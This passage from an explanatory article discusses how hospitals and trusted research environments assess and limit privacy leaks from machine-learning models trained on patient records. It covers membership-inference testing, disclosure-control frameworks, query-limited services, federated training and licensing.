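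| Read the training code | Careless storage of data | Hiding methods that look like normal practice |
| Simulate attacks | Leaks that known attacks exploit | Leaks that need a better attack |

DARE UK also suggests that when training uses random noise, TRE staff should choose the random seed, the number that determines the noise. Otherwise, a dishonest researcher could train the model many times and submit the version that leaked most.

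### A cheaper test for tree models

LiRA typically needs 50 to 100 reference models. Preen and Smith first run two tests that need less computation, to avoid running LiRA on models that are obviously bad. They studied decision trees, random forests and a related method called XGBoost on six small datasets, most of them medical, and attacked about 73,600 combinations of dataset, method and settings.

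The first test uses only the model's settings, so it can be run before training. Preen and Smith ranked combinations of settings by how well LiRA attacked the resulting models, and found that the ranking was similar from one dataset to another. From one dataset of 1,776 intensive-care patients, they derived simple rules to predict which combinations would be in the riskiest fifth. One rule flags most random forests with more than 35 trees if the trees can be more than three splits deep.

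On the other five datasets, the rules were right 91% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the method, but a rule that called every combination safe would be right 80% of the time. The rules flagged between 78% and 98% of the riskiest combinations, which is a fairer measure. Avoiding those combinations usually had little effect on accuracy. In one dataset, ruling out the risky random forests lowered the best achievable AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13.

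The second test applies the old rules for tables and regressions to the trained model. It checks whether the model has too many parameters for its data, whether too few patients share any one prediction, and whether the model predicts any group's outcome with complete certainty. Models that failed all of these checks were almost always vulnerable to LiRA. But many models that passed were also vulnerable, so passing is very little evidence that a model is safe.

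Preen and Smith don't say how many hours or how much money is saved. The saving comes from models that fail early, because they go back for changes before anyone runs LiRA on them. A good model goes through every stage, so it takes slightly more computing than before. Checking in stages is still useful to a researcher who would otherwise submit five bad models before a good one.

Their results also show that testing is hard on small datasets. At the two strictest false-positive rates they examined, LiRA did significantly better than guessing for only 451 and 97 of the 73,600 combinations. These low counts may reflect the test as much as the models. One dataset had 583 patients, so a single false alarm exceeds a rate of 0.1%. A registry of a few hundred people with a rare disease would have the same problem, and its patients are the ones who most need a reliable answer.

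### Dundee's framework and the first users

HIC, a Scottish service run by the University of Dundee, decides each request to move a model separately. Under HIC's *Disclosure control of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning models*, the process starts with a form at the beginning of the project. At the end, a specialist with full access to the model's weights attacks it and writes a report, and HIC keeps the records for later audit. HIC tells researchers in its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* that it can't look for definite proof of a leak, as it would in a table, so it judges how likely one is. HIC reserves the right to refuse a request.

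*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a project's whole life, in six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each of its 28 recommendations is assigned to someone, such as the researcher or the TRE's operator, and marked as "must", "should" or "could". The framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. A model trained on HIV patients and meant for public download would presumably be checked much more closely than one that predicts demand for hospital beds and is available only to the hospital's own staff.

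A related poster, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), simplifies the decision by grouping models by what they output instead of how they learn, so staff don't have to understand every new algorithm. If a model stores records, the TRE should have the data anonymised first or let trusted users query the model without receiving it. For other groups, the only way to estimate the risk is to simulate attacks.

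At least one other TRE now uses these tools. Under Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026), researchers run SACRO-ML while developing a model, and checkers use the results to decide whether to release it, ask for changes or refuse. According to DARE UK's *VISTA*, the summary of a £393,725 project to develop that TRE's systems, the project safely exported outputs from AI models and made previously unfeasible research possible. The summary doesn't give the number of models that passed or failed.

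### What a pass is worth

Passing a check shows only that a model resisted the attacks staff tried. If a hospital had tested the image model from the LiRA experiments with only a simple loss threshold, it might well have released the model. Anyone who had downloaded it by the time LiRA appeared could then have used the new attack on their copy.

Smith and colleagues know this and intend the worst-case attack as an upper limit on what future attackers could do, but the limit is weaker than they suggest. The classifier uses only the model's outputs, so it treats all patients whose predictions have 93% confidence alike, whereas LiRA can detect when 93% is surprisingly high for a particular patient. LiRA can therefore do better on the unusual patients who are most exposed, even though it has less information about the training data. Only differential privacy gives a limit that holds against every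 attack, and it often makes the model less accurate.

Testing each model alone also misses what someone could learn by comparing two. Suppose the hospital releases a new version of its readmission model every January, trained on an updated list of patients. Each version might pass, but comparing them could help identify patients who joined or left the list. DARE UK describes this risk but leaves it out of its recommendations.

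SACRO-ML's attacks suit a model that predicts readmission from a patient's data. They don't test whether a letter-writing model will reproduce a letter from its training data, so the hospital would have to add an extraction test with control letters. Large models are even harder to test, since no TRE could train a hundred copies of a model like Foresight. Fine-tuned models are easier, because checkers can compare them with the original model instead of training copies.

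Setting aside enough records for a reliable test leaves fewer for training. With 1,000 set-aside patients, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means one person, so a single odd record could change the result. With 10,000 it means ten people, but the hospital then has a quarter fewer patients to train on. A data holder with millions of records can do this much more easily than a rare-disease registry can.

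Someone has to interpret even good results. According to DARE UK's *Evaluation of Automated Output Checking and Artificial Intelligence AI Model Risk Assessment* (2023), many TREs, and possibly all, did not feel equipped to judge how much a trained model could disclose. The 2022 recommendations say a few days' training might be enough for someone with a lot of machine learning experience, but probably not for anyone else. They suggest that TREs share a pool of experts and charge researchers for the work.

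The data's owners, who have to approve the limit on risk, may need help too. DARE UK recommends training the committees that review AI projects, and suggests that they could also ask an outside expert. Without that help, they have to trust the TRE's assessment, which relies largely on software. Preen and Smith, who both worked on SACRO-ML, say that their own quicker tests can't certify a model as safe, so a model that passes isn't necessarily anonymous. The reviews would still catch stored records, gross overfitting and the worst random forests, which are probably the leaks an honest researcher is most likely to cause.

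### What refusal costs

If a model can't leave the secure environment, other scientists can't check it. Smith and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, because research that nobody can reproduce is hard to trust. A paper may report that a model for predicting hospital readmission has an AUC of 0.80, but a hospital with older or poorer patients can't test whether the model works for those patients.

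If a model has to stay inside a trusted research environment (TRE), the TRE can partly make up for this by letting other approved researchers rerun the saved code. They could then check whether the original result was reported honestly, but not whether the model works elsewhere, and patients whose doctors could have used the model would still not benefit.

Data custodians reasonably reply that nobody can control what happens to a model once it leaves the environment. Ritchie and colleagues also point out that a perceived leak can do as much damage as a real one. Trusted research environments (TREs) depend on the public's willingness to have their records used. Computer scientists tend to ask how often an attack is right, whereas data holders want to prevent anyone from thinking they have identified someone, even wrongly.

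It's hard to see how any model could meet that second standard, because anyone can run a bad membership attack on a harmless model and believe the result. If a data holder insists on that standard, no test will help, and a ban is the only consistent policy. A more workable rule would set the acceptable rate of correct identifications in advance, as DARE UK recommends, and accept that some people will draw unfounded conclusions.

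As of 2022, the GRAIMATTER team had searched for real data breaches caused by trained models and found none, although it found many from other sources. The team attributed this to the technology being new, and victims of such an attack would seldom know about it. Still, the lack of recorded cases is a reason to weigh the known loss from refusing to release a useful model against the risk of a breach.

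*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes that trusted research environments sort biological data by hazard, control the riskiest kinds most strictly, and extend output checking to block dangerous sequences and laboratory protocols. A test for leaked records would not catch this kind of hazard, because the danger lies in what the model has learned.

### Keeping the model and answering questions

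Refusing to hand over the file needn't mean refusing all use. The hospital could keep the readmission model on its own server and let the outside doctor query it:

1. The doctor logs in and enters a patient's details.
2. The server checks that the account is allowed to use the model and has not exceeded its limit.
3. It runs the model and returns an answer, perhaps "high risk" instead of a probability.
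4. It records who asked what.

Hiding a model's weights and limiting how often users can query it rules out attacks that need the weights or many thousands of attempts. DARE UK advises having an outside party test these limits, and warns that they are much easier to break when built into software on the user's own machine than when enforced on a secure web server.

A query limit hardly affects membership inference. LiRA needs only one answer from the target model for each person, because the attacker trains the reference models elsewhere. An employer checking on one worker would send a single query, which would look like any other in the log. Logging is better at revealing someone who tests a thousand people in an afternoon. Returning "high risk" without a probability helps more, because LiRA relies on the model's exact confidence, although a doctor may want the probability too.

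Under DARE UK's recommendations, a service with robust limits counts as giving users only anonymous data, and a trusted research environment (TRE) may not need to simulate attacks on the underlying model. That seems too lenient, because a membership attack needs so little information. The hospital should at least run the attacks using the same kind of answer that users will see.

A service also shifts some of the privacy risk to new patients, whose details the doctor would send to another hospital every morning. That hospital would have to protect those details and keep the server running for as long as anyone relied on it.

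### Sending the model to the data

Federated training helps when several hospitals want a joint model and none will hand over its records. Each hospital trains the model on its own records, which stay at the hospital, and sends the weight changes to a server. The server averages the changes and sends the result back to the hospitals, and the process repeats for many rounds.

The updates that do move can give records away. For a logistic regression, the gradient that one patient contributes is

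gradient = (p − y) × x

where x is the list of the patient's facts, p is the predicted chance of readmission, and y is 1 if the patient came back and 0 if not. The model also has a constant term, whose gradient is just p − y. Suppose a hospital sends an update based on one patient, and the gradient is −0.4 for the constant and −28.4 for age. Dividing one by the other gives 71, the patient's age, and the same division reveals every other fact in the record. An update based on 400 patients is a blend and much harder to unpick, but the server receives a new blend in every round.

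*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls federated learning "orchestration, not a guarantee". Hospitals can add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the total of their updates. This protects the updates, but the finished model may still have memorised patient data. Secure aggregation also makes a dishonest partner harder to spot, because the server can no longer compare one hospital's update with another's. DARE UK therefore recommends testing the final model for leaks before release, as if one hospital had trained it alone.

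The technology works well enough to use. Based on six trial projects involving more than ten British trusted research environments, DARE UK reported in 2026 that research across several organisations is achievable and that the remaining barriers are mostly governance, policy and coordination.

### Releasing the model to approved people

The hospital could also give the doctor the model file under a licence that forbids attacking it, passing it on or using it for anything but patient care. A public register could list who has a copy and why. Licensing is the simplest arrangement for the doctor, who can run the model without a connection to the hospital.

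Releasing the model file leaves every kind of leak open to whoever holds it. How much this matters depends on what the holder can already see. Under NIH's rule, people who receive a generative model must also be approved to use the data, so they learn little that they couldn't look up, and the main danger is that someone steals or mislays the file. For a doctor who has never had access to a hospital's records, a leak would reveal new information. The hospital can use a licence to punish misuse that comes to light, but it would have no log to show that misuse had happened.

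Simulated attacks therefore matter more here than for a model that stays on a server. If the readmission model resists them, a licence adds some protection against better attacks that may come later. If the attacks succeed, the hospital would be relying entirely on the doctor's honesty and the security of the doctor's computer.
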